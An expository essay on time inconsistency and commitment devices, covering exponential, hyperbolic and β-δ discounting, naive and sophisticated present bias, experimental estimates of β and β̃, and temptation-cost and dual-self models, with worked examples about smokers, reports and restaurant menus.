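# Commitment Devices, Self-Control and Time Inconsistency as Evidence of What People Endorse

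## Time inconsistency, commitment devices and the question they raise

Time inconsistency occurs when a person's ranking of the same dated options changes merely because time has passed. For example, someone decides on Sunday to get up early on Monday, then stays in bed on Monday despite having learned nothing new overnight. Philosophers have written about such lapses since Plato, and economists began to model them formally in the 1950s. They are a particular problem for economics because economists usually infer what people want from what they choose.

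Smoking is the standard example. A smoker who wants to quit gives her cigarettes to a friend in the morning and tells the friend to keep them whatever she says later. In the evening she asks for them back. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) listed having a friend police one's cigarettes among the ordinary tricks people play on themselves, along with putting the alarm clock across the room. He also described a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in self-disgust and three hours later goes out looking for an open shop. Some people go further. Radiolab's *You v. You* tells of Zelda Gamson, who tried for decades to stop smoking and finally made a contract with a friend, Mary Belenky, to make herself quit.

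The smoker has made two clear requests, and the friend with the packet cannot honor both. Which one shows what the smoker wants? In a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asked of this problem, "how do we decide which side we are on?"

### Discounting, and when it reverses a ranking

Discounting a future benefit means giving it less weight than the same benefit now. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) recounts that for much of the twentieth century economists assumed exponential discounting, in which each extra day of waiting multiplies the weight by the same factor, δ, so a benefit d days away has the weight δ^d. Psychologists first proposed hyperbolic discounting to describe how animals respond to delay. Its weights fall steeply at first and then level off, usually following the formula 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steep the fall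 is.

A very impatient exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 per day and a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 each choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The table shows what each option is worth to each person when the offer is made.

| Option | Exponential, 0.9^d | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + d) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| $110 tomorrow | 99.00 | 55.00 |
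| $100 in 30 days | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| $110 in 31 days | 4.20 | 3.44 |

The exponential discounter takes the earlier payment both times. A thirty-day delay multiplies the value of both payments by the same factor, 0.9^30, so it cannot change which one is preferred. The same is true for any δ. A more patient person, with δ = 0.95, would wait for the $110 both times. The hyperbolic discounter takes the $100 when it is available today but prefers to wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away.

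The hyperbolic discounter begins the month intending to wait for the $110. Nine days before the $100 is due, the two options are worth the same (100/10 and 110/11), and from then on the discounter prefers the $100, even though the payments and their dates haven't changed.

The dollars in this example represent satisfaction. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, stress that discounting applies to utility when a person experiences it, and that someone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest. They also show why small amounts of daily impatience are hard to reconcile with the exponential formula. At a constant rate, a person who cares 1% more about today than tomorrow would give a day one year away 0.99^365, or about 0.026, of the weight they give today. Nobody cares forty times more about now than about next year, so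 the steep part of the curve must lie close to the present. Most economists now represent this with a single extra penalty on everything later than now (the β-δ model) instead of the full hyperbola.

Exponential discounting is the only rule of its kind that never produces such reversals. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) proves this by considering a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan at any date. The person will keep to the plan only if the relative weight of any two future years stays the same as they approach. In 1956, the years 1957 and 1958 are one and two years away; in 1957, they are zero and one year away. So the weight at two years divided by the weight at one must equal the weight at one divided by the weight at zero, and so on for later years. Only a constant discount factor per year meets this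 condition. With weights of 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in years, a one-year wait reduces value by half if it starts now but by only a third if it starts next year.

The result holds only if the weight a person gives a date depends on how far off it is, not on which date it is. Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, the weight he gives that date need not change as it approaches, so no conflict follows, however special the date is.

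That condition complicates the evidence. Researchers have often put both pairs of options to people on a single day and treated a switch between them as a sign of time inconsistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, points out that the two answers do not contradict each other. A student short of cash this week may want $100 today over $110 in a week, prefer to wait when the choice concerns next month, and still prefer to wait when next month comes. Halevy separates three properties:

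- Stationarity: on a given day, the ranking of two payments depends on the gap between them and not on how far off they both are.
- Time invariance: the person weighs delays in the same way whatever the date on which they choose.
- Time consistency: the ranking of the same dated payments does not change as the date of choosing moves.

Any two of these imply the third, so a same-day switch (a failure of stationarity) proves inconsistency only for someone whose preferences are also time invariant. To measure all three, Halevy had students at the University of British Columbia choose between a sooner payment of $10 or $100 and varying amounts a week later. The sooner payment was immediate in the first choice and four weeks away in the second. Four weeks later, the students faced the second choice again, now with the sooner payment immediate. More than half were time consistent, but a quarter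 of those had failed the same-day test, and about half of the inconsistent students had passed it. The study convincingly shows that the same-day test, the usual shortcut, misclassifies people in both directions. But the payments were money, so O'Donoghue and Rabin's warning applies, and the study is a poor guide to how common inconsistency is over cigarettes or exercise.

### Binding oneself

Strotz saw that someone who does not notice the conflict will keep making plans and dropping them. Someone who does notice it can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out, or can precommit by removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve monthly installments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. Economists now call people naive if they are unaware of their own future inconsistency, sophisticated if they foresee it fully,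 and partially naive if they are in between. A smoker who promises every evening to quit tomorrow, and believes it every time, is naive. One who gives the packet away expects to want it back, so she is at least partly sophisticated.

The packet in the friend's pocket is a commitment device, an arrangement a person enters to restrict their own future options or make them less attractive. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, could not define the term in one line and added two conditions. The arrangement must mainly help the person carry out a plan they might otherwise undermine, and it must not be a strategic move against someone else. Ericson and Laibson make the same distinction with two examples. A smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet is using a commitment device in this sense, but a general who burns a bridge behind her army to show the enemy that her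 troops cannot retreat is not.

Both conditions concern motive, which cannot be inferred from the terms of a deal. Some borrowers take out a loan for the cash, while others may want the discipline of required regular payments. A shopper who buys one candy bar instead of a box may be rationing herself, or may expect to want only one. Bryan and colleagues therefore accept that nobody can identify a commitment device from choice data alone.

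A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses. A reflective preference is the ranking the person would stand by after consideration, which may differ from what they choose. The smoker's behavior reveals a preference for going without in the morning and for smoking in the evening. Both are real choices, so the friend can't decide what to do just by respecting revealed preferences. Bryan and colleagues use a related term, "normative" preferences, for those that a researcher has declared correct, and they openly acknowledge that the label is a judgment.

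### The argument from commitment

Many people find it obvious that the friend should keep the cigarettes. The reasoning behind that reaction has four steps:

1. People choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes.
2. Some of them pay, or give something up, to bind themselves to the advance choice.
3. So the advance choice is the one they endorse on reflection.
4. So a person or system that serves them should follow the advance choice.

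Anyone who learns preferences from behavior has to take a position on step 3, because the same choices support opposite advice depending on which ones count as lapses. AI developers face this problem whenever they train on what users click, accept or rate, and whenever they use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

Step 1 is hard to deny as a description of behavior. Bryan and colleagues cite polls in which 74% of American smokers said they would like to give up, and estimates that only about 4% to 7% of attempts succeed. It is less clear what a change of choice means. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack when ordering a week ahead, but only about a fifth did so when unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time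 Inconsistency*, show how people whose preferences are fully consistent over time could shift in the same direction. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day, which would make the healthy snack better by 5 units of utility, and an 80% chance of feeling normal, which would make the unhealthy one better by 1. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 units, so everyone orders it. On the day, the four-fifths who feel normal switch, and their revised choice is better informed because they now know how they feel.

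Step 2 also has support, though less than one might expect. In the snack experiment reported in *When choice matters*, 68.5% of participants wanted to lock in their choice beforehand, and some of them were locking in the unhealthy snack. But Ericson and Laibson list the rarity of pure commitment in markets among the field's open questions. Strotz had already offered a reason for it: people do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, and they will give something up to keep options open as well as to close them. A person who declines to bind herself may therefore feel the conflict as sharply as one who accepts.

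The argument is weakest at step 3. Bryan and colleagues give the example of Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. When she signs, she thinks the benefit of running exceeds the pain, but she expects to think otherwise on the road. If her first judgment is right and the penalty is enough to keep her running, the contract serves her. But memories of pain fade, and she will have fresher information about how much it hurts while she is running, so she may be underestimating the pain when she signs. We can't tell from the contract which of her two judgments is better, only that she expected them to differ.

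Even if step 3 is sound, step 4 does not follow without a further principle about when others may enforce a person's wishes against her. Schelling observed that under American law a weight-loss resort may not hold a guest who asks to leave, even if she asked on arrival to be held.

### Other reasons for asking

Some people accept a commitment without having a plan for it to protect. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited the gym some minimum number of times in four weeks. They also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* times than that. Between 27% and 34% took the contract for fewer visits, depending on the threshold, and about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, which no single goal explains. Carrera and colleagues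 attribute the pattern largely to errors in valuing unfamiliar offers, and possibly in part to a general readiness to accept whatever is offered.

People may also commit themselves because of someone else. A smoker may hand over her cigarettes because her friend disapproves of smoking, or because refusing would look weak. Bryan and colleagues report strong evidence from developing countries that people seek commitment devices when bargaining with spouses, relatives and neighbors. This motive falls outside their definition, but an account that keeps savings from a husband can look the same in a bank's records as one that keeps them from the saver. The helper also has preferences. Schelling admitted that, after quitting smoking himself, he preferred the people near him not to smoke.

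A request for restraint can also come from a passing mood. As a boy, Schelling saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Each night he made that decision while warm, then woke up cold and cursed himself for it. The advance choice was deliberate and consistent, but it was easy to make before he was cold. Schelling also came to distrust using a person's later gratitude to decide such cases. His example is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*, who begs for release while sailors hold him down and a blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab might well thank them afterwards, but if they then told him the other leg needed the same treatment, he might want to take his thanks back. Schelling could not say which response should count.

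In the last case the person would have kept to the plan anyway. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, asked laboratory participants whether they wanted a tempting story to be available to them, then used a random draw to decide whether they got their wish. By their stated preferences, a quarter to a third wanted the story out of reach although they expected to resist it. When the draw left it within reach, virtually all of them did resist. Their advance and later choices agreed, and they wanted to avoid the effort of resisting. An observer could have correctly inferred from their request which option they endorsed, but would have been wrong to predict that they would give in.

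## Present bias and people's awareness of it

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later. Economists usually represent it with the quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ, model. A person deciding today ranks plans by

U₀ = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is the utility they experience today, u₁ the utility they experience in the next period, and so on. δ is an ordinary discount factor. β, which is at most 1, shrinks all future utility by the same proportion; when β equals 1, the person is an exponential discounter. As Ericson and Laibson recount, Phelps and Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. Laibson applied it to a single person's choices over time in a 1994 dissertation and a 1997 article.

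O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate present bias with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would put the work off. In the model, with δ equal to 1, β reduces the weight of both jobs equally in February because both lie in the future, so people prefer the shorter one. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight count as 8β, so anyone with β below 7/8 postpones. The ranking changes only when the first job becomes immediate, whereas the hyperbolic discounter choosing between $100 and $110 switched nine days ahead.

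In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin say that economists adopted β largely for convenience, but that many now think it captures the psychology better than the hyperbola. They concede that little evidence compares the two directly. The model also doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. If a researcher fits it to monthly data that combine thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, the estimated impatience will be very large and a poor guide to how the same person trades off today against a day next month.

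A present-biased person's choice today depends partly on what she expects to do later. The model therefore needs a second parameter, perceived present bias or β̃ (some papers write β̂), which is the β she believes her future selves will have. A sophisticated person has β̃ = β, while a naive person has β̃ = 1. In 2001, O'Donoghue and Rabin developed the case of a partially naive person, whose β̃ is between β and 1.

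### One task, four Saturdays

The 1999 paper shows how much awareness matters. In its example, someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday must give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report for work. The films improve each week, so the loss from missing one is 3, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it does not affect which week she chooses. Each week she can write the report or wait, but she cannot commit herself to a later date, and if she reaches week 4 without writing it, she must write it then. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a loss today counts in full and a loss on any later Saturday counts half.

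A time-consistent person writes the report in week 1, at a cost of 3. The table shows what the two present-biased people compare.

| Week | Cost of writing now | What the naif expects from waiting | Naif | What the sophisticate expects from waiting | Sophisticate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (half of 5, in week 2) | waits | 2.5 (half of 5, in week 2) | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (half of 8, in week 3) | waits | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | writes |
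| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | waits | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | no choice | writes | no choice | would write |

The naif puts the report off three times, each time expecting to write it the following week, and then has to write it in the last week and miss the best film. The sophisticate reasons backwards from week 3, when she knows she would give in and leave the report to week 4. In week 2 she therefore compares 5 with 6.5 and writes it. She knows this in week 1, so she can safely put it off once.

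Now suppose she has a coupon for one film and cannot afford any others. The same numbers are now immediate rewards. A time-consistent person waits for week 4 and gets 13.

| Week | Value of going now | What the naif expects from waiting | Naif | What the sophisticate expects from waiting | Sophisticate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | waits | 2.5 (half of 5, in week 2) | goes |
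| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | waits | 4 (half of 8, in week 3) | would go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | goes | 6.5 (half of 13, in week 4) | would go |
| 4 | 13 | no choice | would go | no choice | would go |

The naif gets 8 because she holds out for the first two weeks, wrongly confident that she will keep doing so. The sophisticate gets only 3 because she foresees that she would give in during week 3. That makes holding out in week 2 pointless, which in turn makes holding out in week 1 pointless.

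The naif and the sophisticate have the same preferences in both stories and differ only in what they believe about themselves, so an observer who ignores beliefs would misread them. The sophisticate who uses her coupon on the mediocre film in week 1 still prefers the best film at that moment. If someone could guarantee that she would wait until week 4, she would value the best film at 6.5 today, more than twice what she gets from the mediocre one. She would give up something to have a commitment device. The naif would see no use for one, because she thinks she will wait anyway.

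Awareness can also produce behavior that looks like the opposite of present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must write a paper over a weekend and will miss a sports event whichever day she chooses. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday night and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. The events she would miss on those three days are worth 3, 8 and 13. A consistent person writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. A sophisticate with β = 0.5 knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, because writing would then be worth 1 to her (9 − 8) and waiting 2.5. She therefore writes on Friday, when writing immediately is worth 3 to her (6 − 3) and writing on Sunday is worth 2.5. Someone watching might conclude that she was unusually diligent or cared little about quality.

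### When a small bias does great damage

In this one-task model, sophisticates never act later than naifs with the same preferences. When the task is unpleasant right away and its benefits come later, acting earlier protects sophisticates from procrastination, and they always do at least as well as naifs from a long-run point of view. When the task is enjoyable right away and its drawbacks come later, acting earlier often hurts them, but it can also help, because a sophisticate may take a modest treat early and so avoid a later one with much worse consequences.

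O'Donoghue and Rabin also prove that even a bias close to zero can cause large losses, for naifs when costs are immediate and for sophisticates when rewards are immediate. Suppose β = 0.9 and the cost of a chore starts at 100 and grows by 10% a week for 21 weeks. Each week, the naif weighs next week's cost at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's, so he waits, and by the last week the chore costs 673. A sophisticate would delay by a week at most, because she takes her future delays into account. If the same numbers are rewards, the naif waits until the second-to-last week and collects 612. The sophisticate knows she would take the reward that week, so she would take it a week earlier, and the same reasoning applied to each earlier week leads her to take 100 in the first.

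Partial awareness may not help much either. In the report-writing example, a person with β = 0.5 and β̃ = 0.65 understands 70% of her bias. In week 2 she predicts that next week she will compare a cost of 8 with 0.65 × 13 = 8.45 and write the report. So she waits, and ends up incurring the cost of 13, as a complete naif would. Her behavior would change only if β̃ fell below 8/13, or about 0.62. Evidence that people know they have a self-control problem therefore does not show that they know enough to plan around it.

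### Why money is a poor measure

When people can borrow and save freely, their choices between payments on different dates reflect the market interest rate rather than β, so those choices can't be used to estimate β.

A shortage of cash could make people impatient for the money, but O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is unlikely to matter in most experiments. They add that a present-biased person may even prefer to be paid later. A sophisticate may want to keep the money out of her own reach, and a naif may keep postponing the effort of arranging her retirement savings. Many participants still turn down the payment that would make them richer, and why remains an open question.

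People may favor an earlier payment because they doubt the later one will arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any payment not made today never comes. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $99 on average, less than $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is still worth $99 on average, compared with $90 for $100 in 30 days. Someone choosing by these averages would make the same choices as a person with β = 0.9, although her preferences may be consistent over time. The trouble of collecting a later payment can have a similar effect. Ericson and Laibson list temptation, the risk that the other party won't pay, and distorted forecasts of the future among the possible causes of choices that favor the present.

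Researchers can make earlier and later payments equally risky and troublesome by delaying both, but this also removes present bias if the bias concerns only what happens now. *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, addressed this problem by making same-day payments either straight after the session or at the close of business. It presents its results as evidence of present bias over money.

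In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All used a method in which participants divide a budget of money or work between two dates instead of choosing one date. On average people were present-biased, but estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money. In the money studies, the delay before the supposedly immediate payment also affected the estimates. Imai and colleagues found modest selective reporting in favor of present bias, and correcting for it weakened the difference between money and other rewards. That difference is therefore probably real, but smaller than the published estimates suggest.

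### Measuring β and β̃ with unpleasant work

Work is a better test of present bias than money because people can save money for later but can't save an hour of work. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) had participants divide tasks between two dates, and ran a companion study with money. They estimated β at 0.89 for effort, clearly below 1, and at 0.99 for money, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Participants who showed more present bias over work were also more likely to want a binding commitment. That is some evidence that they knew about their bias, but the study did not measure β̃.

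To measure how aware people are of their present bias, a researcher has to compare what they predict with what they later choose. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions showed little sign that they expected this. The group's estimated β̃ was 1.00 to 1.01, so Augenblick and Rabin could not reject complete naivete. In an earlier version of the paper, they used estimates for individuals and put awareness at 9% to 18% of the bias. At the upper end, someone with a β of 0.83 would have a β̃ of about 0.97.

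These estimates assume the same β and β̃ for pay and effort, because all the pay came after all the work and the experiment could not separate bias over one from bias over the other. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, relaxed this assumption with a three-day online experiment. Participants chose and predicted amounts of transcription work for each day at five different wages, and received all their pay on the third evening. Both work and pay could be immediate or delayed, depending on the day of the decision. The main analysis covers 80 of the 138 people who started, partly because the researchers excluded those whose answers most often broke basic rules such as working more for a higher wage.

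The participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a gap of 10%. The table compares the resulting estimates with earlier ones. It includes a 2024 study by Fedyk that used Augenblick and Rabin's approach and also asked participants to predict other people's choices.

| Study | β for effort | β for money | β̃ for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.99 | not measured |
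| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | assumed equal to effort | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | assumed equal to effort | 1.03–1.05 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70–0.79 | 0.93–1.09 | 0.80–0.88 |

Ranges show how the estimate varied between versions of the analysis. All four studies find present bias over effort, and neither of the two that measured it separately over money finds any on average. The evidence on awareness is much less settled. Cerrone and colleagues describe their participants as partially sophisticated, but the gap between their β and β̃ is not statistically significant. In their preferred models, β̃ does not differ significantly from 1 either, although a simpler regression shows that participants expected some bias. The study is too small to show whether people foresaw all of their bias or only a little.

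Differences in design may also explain why these participants seem more aware than Augenblick and Rabin's. They predicted their behavior only a day or two ahead, which is easier than predicting it weeks ahead. Asking for predictions can also change behavior. If researchers pay well for accuracy, a sophisticated participant can predict a large amount of work and use the bonus to make herself do it. Cerrone and colleagues kept their bonus to 20 pence for this reason.

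The averages include some people who are biased toward the future. Among the 77 participants for whom Cerrone and colleagues estimated individual values, 20 both showed and predicted this bias, choosing more work for today than for later. Another 39 both showed and predicted present bias, so about three-quarters of the 77 predicted the direction of their bias correctly, though not necessarily its size. Fedyk's participants estimated other people's β at 0.87, close to the true figure, but expected no present bias of their own. This suggests that people understand present bias in general but fail to apply that understanding to their own plans.

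### Could something else produce these results?

Doubt about payment cannot easily explain the effort results. When participants are paid on the same evening whether they work today or tomorrow, any mistrust of the payer or difficulty valuing delayed money applies equally to both options. But people also learn things between an advance choice and the day itself, such as how tired or busy they are. Strack and Taubinsky illustrate the problem with invented data resembling those of Augenblick and colleagues. Workers choosing in advance split a job equally between two dates, but when the first date arrives, they choose to do an average of 45% of it then.

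To estimate β from this, an analyst needs to know how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant as more of it is done on one day. Suppose the unpleasantness of doing a share x of the job is x^γ. Analysts usually assume that workers learn on the first date how hard the work will be on both dates, and that the two surprises are independent and follow the same distribution. Under these assumptions, β is roughly (0.45/0.55)^(γ − 1), which is 0.82 if γ is 2 and 0.67 if γ is 3. Under other assumptions that Strack and Taubinsky regard as equally plausible, the same data fit values of β from 0.15 to 8.17. A value above 1 means a bias toward the future.

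In the snack example, consistent people switch once they know how they feel, so an observer who sees only choices cannot tell them from present-biased people. It helps to also ask how much each person would pay to have one snack instead of the other. If people are consistent, the average amount they would pay on the day exactly equals what each would have paid in advance. With present bias, the two amounts would differ.

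The method requires money to have the same value on both dates. Strack and Taubinsky consider this plausible in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, where people chose how much to work at different wages. Strack and Taubinsky therefore conclude in the final version of their paper, published in 2026, that researchers can identify time inconsistency when they can price preferences in this way. This gives Augenblick and Rabin's estimate of 0.83 a firmer basis than estimates that rely only on how people divide work between dates.

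Uncertainty may even lead experimenters to underestimate present bias. In most of these studies, a random draw decides which of a participant's many choices will count, so no single choice is certain to have consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once just before starting. Present bias was far greater for a choice whose consequence was both immediate and certain. If the result holds up, the usual designs produce values of β that are too close to 1 for decisions with certain consequences, such as lighting a cigarette.

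A mistaken forecast about the work is harder to rule out, even with prices. Someone with no present bias who underestimates how tedious transcription will be would sign up for more of it in advance than on the day, and would predict that they would stick to the larger amount. An analyst would estimate a β below 1 and a β̃ of 1, close to what Augenblick and Rabin found. Experience with the tasks makes this explanation less likely, since their participants worked over seven weeks and Cerrone and colleagues gave theirs practice tasks before any choices. But if people cut back because they discovered how unpleasant the work is, a helper who enforced the original plan would be holding them to a plan based on a mistake.

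## Temptation-cost and dual-self models

In the β-δ model, a person binds herself only if she expects to choose differently later. The model doesn't explain a smoker who is sure she can get through the evening without a cigarette but would still rather have none in the house, because resisting is tiring. Economists have built several models that explain her preference. In these models, people can want commitment even if they rank their options the same way over time, either because resisting temptation takes effort or because they sometimes act against their own preferences.

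### The cost of a burger left uneaten

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who picks a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Her morning choice is between menus, meaning sets of meals from which she will later order. Each meal x has two values. Its commitment utility, u(x), is how good it would be if it were the only meal on offer. Its temptation value, v(x), is how strongly she will crave it at lunch. A menu A is worth

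U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the meals on the menu. At lunch she orders the meal with the highest u + v. The menu is then worth the u of that meal minus a temptation cost, which is the gap between the highest v on the menu and the v of the meal she orders.

Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, while a burger has u = 4 and v = 5. The table also shows what happens if the craving for the burger rises to 8.

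| Menu | Burger's v is 5 | Burger's v is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 10 − 5 = 5 (orders salad) | 12 − 8 = 4 (orders burger) |
| Burger only | 9 − 5 = 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |

When the burger's v is 5, she orders the salad from the full menu, because its u + v is 10 and the burger's is 9. Resisting the burger has a temptation cost of 5, so in the morning she would give up anything less than 5 units of utility to have it taken off the menu. When the burger's v is 8, she gives in. She then has no temptation cost, but she eats a meal she values at 4 instead of 10.

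The formula follows from four assumptions about how people rank menus. Three adapt standard assumptions about choice under risk. The fourth, set betweenness, is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. In the example, the combined menu is worth 5, between salad alone at 10 and the burger alone at 4. It is worse than salad alone because the burger tempts her, and better than the burger alone because she will order the salad. Only someone who is tempted but resists values the combined menu strictly between the two. Someone who felt no temptation would value it at 10, and someone who always gave in would value it at 4.

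Set betweenness also reflects the idea that only the most tempting item matters. If the restaurant adds a cake with u = 3 and v = 4, the full menu is still worth 5, because the burger is more tempting than the cake.

Gul and Pesendorfer stress that this person's preferences are the same in the morning and at lunch. She always prefers eating salad with no burger in sight to eating salad next to one, so she is unambiguously better off without the burger. In Strotz's model, by contrast, removing an option helps the earlier self at the expense of the later one, so someone has to decide whose ranking should count.

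### A planner, a doer and the cost of control

Other economists model a person as two selves. Ericson and Laibson trace the idea to Greek philosophy and to Adam Smith, who set short-sighted passions against an inner spectator who does not feel present appetites. In 1981, Thaler and Shefrin turned the idea into an economic model of saving. A "doer" decides what to spend and cares only about the present, while a "planner" cares about the person's whole life. The planner can make the doer less eager to spend, which takes willpower, or can limit how much the doer can spend, for example by putting money into a pension.

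Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, extended this approach to other decisions. Each period has two steps:

1. The long-run self decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants at that moment, at a cost in utility to both.
2. The short-run self takes whichever action it now likes best.

The two selves agree about what is pleasant now, but only the long-run self cares about later periods. Suppose a cigarette tonight gives 5 units of pleasure and does 8 units of harm later, and the effort of resisting it is a loss of 2.5 units, half the pleasure forgone. Smoking is worth 5 − 8 = −3 to the long-run self and resisting is worth −2.5, so the smoker resists. On a night when the loss from resisting equals the full pleasure forgone, resisting is worth −5, so she smokes. On both nights she would be better off with no cigarette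 in the house, which is worth 0. She can easily arrange that the day before, because that day's short-run self does not care about tomorrow's cigarette. An observer would see her make a plan and break it, although the long-run self ranks the outcomes the same way throughout.

In the model, people can limit their spending in advance with almost no effort by keeping their savings in a bank and withdrawing cash before they are in a position to spend it. The model therefore also predicts that an unexpected cash payment is harder to save than the same amount paid into the bank, and that people will spend a small enough cash windfall in full.

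Fudenberg and Levine also used experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when their minds were busy. They took these results as a reason to think that the cost of self-control rises more than proportionately with the amount used. If it does, adding a dish she doesn't order can change what she orders for lunch. Suppose the cost of resisting is the square of the gap in v, divided by ten. With only salad (u = 10, v = 0) and a burger (u = 4, v = 5) on the menu, the salad is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the burger 4, so she orders salad. If the restaurant adds a cake with u = 0 and v = 9, the salad falls to 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 and the burger to 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, while the cake is worth 0. She orders the burger as a compromise. Someone who saw only that order might conclude that she likes burgers better than salad, or that she had changed her mind.

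*Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) showed that the dual-self model's predictions depend too heavily on exactly when decisions take place if the short-run self cares only about the current period. Even adding periods in which nothing happens can change the predictions. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks a little way ahead. This makes the model more believable, but it also gives researchers one more thing to estimate.

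### Cues that trigger mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, put forward a different explanation for addiction. They assume that addicts often use a drug by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they understand this about themselves. In each period of their model:

1. In a calm state, the person decides how to spend her time and whether to use the drug. She can go where cues are common, stay away from them, or pay to enter rehabilitation, where she cannot use.
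2. Unless she is in rehabilitation, a cue may put her into a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug whatever she planned or prefers.
3. If she uses, she becomes more sensitive to cues in the next period. If she abstains, she becomes less sensitive.

Suppose a smoker who has quit values an evening in a bar at 3, an evening at home at 1, and a relapse at −10. If the chance of a triggered relapse is 40% in the bar and 10% at home, the bar is worth 3 − 4 = −1 on average and home is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so she stays at home. If heavier smoking in the past had raised those chances to 60% and 30%, the bar would be worth −3 and home −2. She would then pay up to 2 for a program that made smoking impossible.

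Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, connect the hot mode to a brain system that learns which actions bring quick rewards in which circumstances. For most goods, its forecasts are useful, and slower reasoning can override them when necessary. Addictive drugs act on this system directly and distort what it learns. Bernheim and Rangel do not treat every impulsive choice, or even every use of an addictive drug, as a mistake.

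Some of Bernheim and Rangel's evidence is hard to fit into a model in which people always choose what they most want at the time. Addicts sometimes describe their drug use as a mistake while it is happening. American soldiers addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often after coming home than other young male addicts did, plausibly because they met fewer familiar cues. Recovering addicts also admit themselves to locked facilities, and Bernheim and Rangel say this is often because they expect cravings and want to control how they respond. That motive doesn't fit the temptation-cost model well, since people who locked themselves in to avoid the effort of resisting would expect the facility to spare them the craving.

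### Where the models disagree

All of these models can explain why a smoker gives her cigarettes to a friend, but they give the friend different information about her.

| Model | Who wants commitment | What a choice in the moment reflects | Does resisting do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | People who expect to give in | Preferences at that moment, with less weight on the future | No |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | People who expect temptation, even if they will resist it | A compromise between u and v | Yes |
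| Fudenberg and Levine | People who expect to need self-control, even if they will succeed | Long-run goals, less the cost of pursuing them at that moment | Yes |
| Bernheim and Rangel | People who know that cues can make them lapse | Preferences in the calm state, but not in the hot mode | No, but avoiding cues can be costly |

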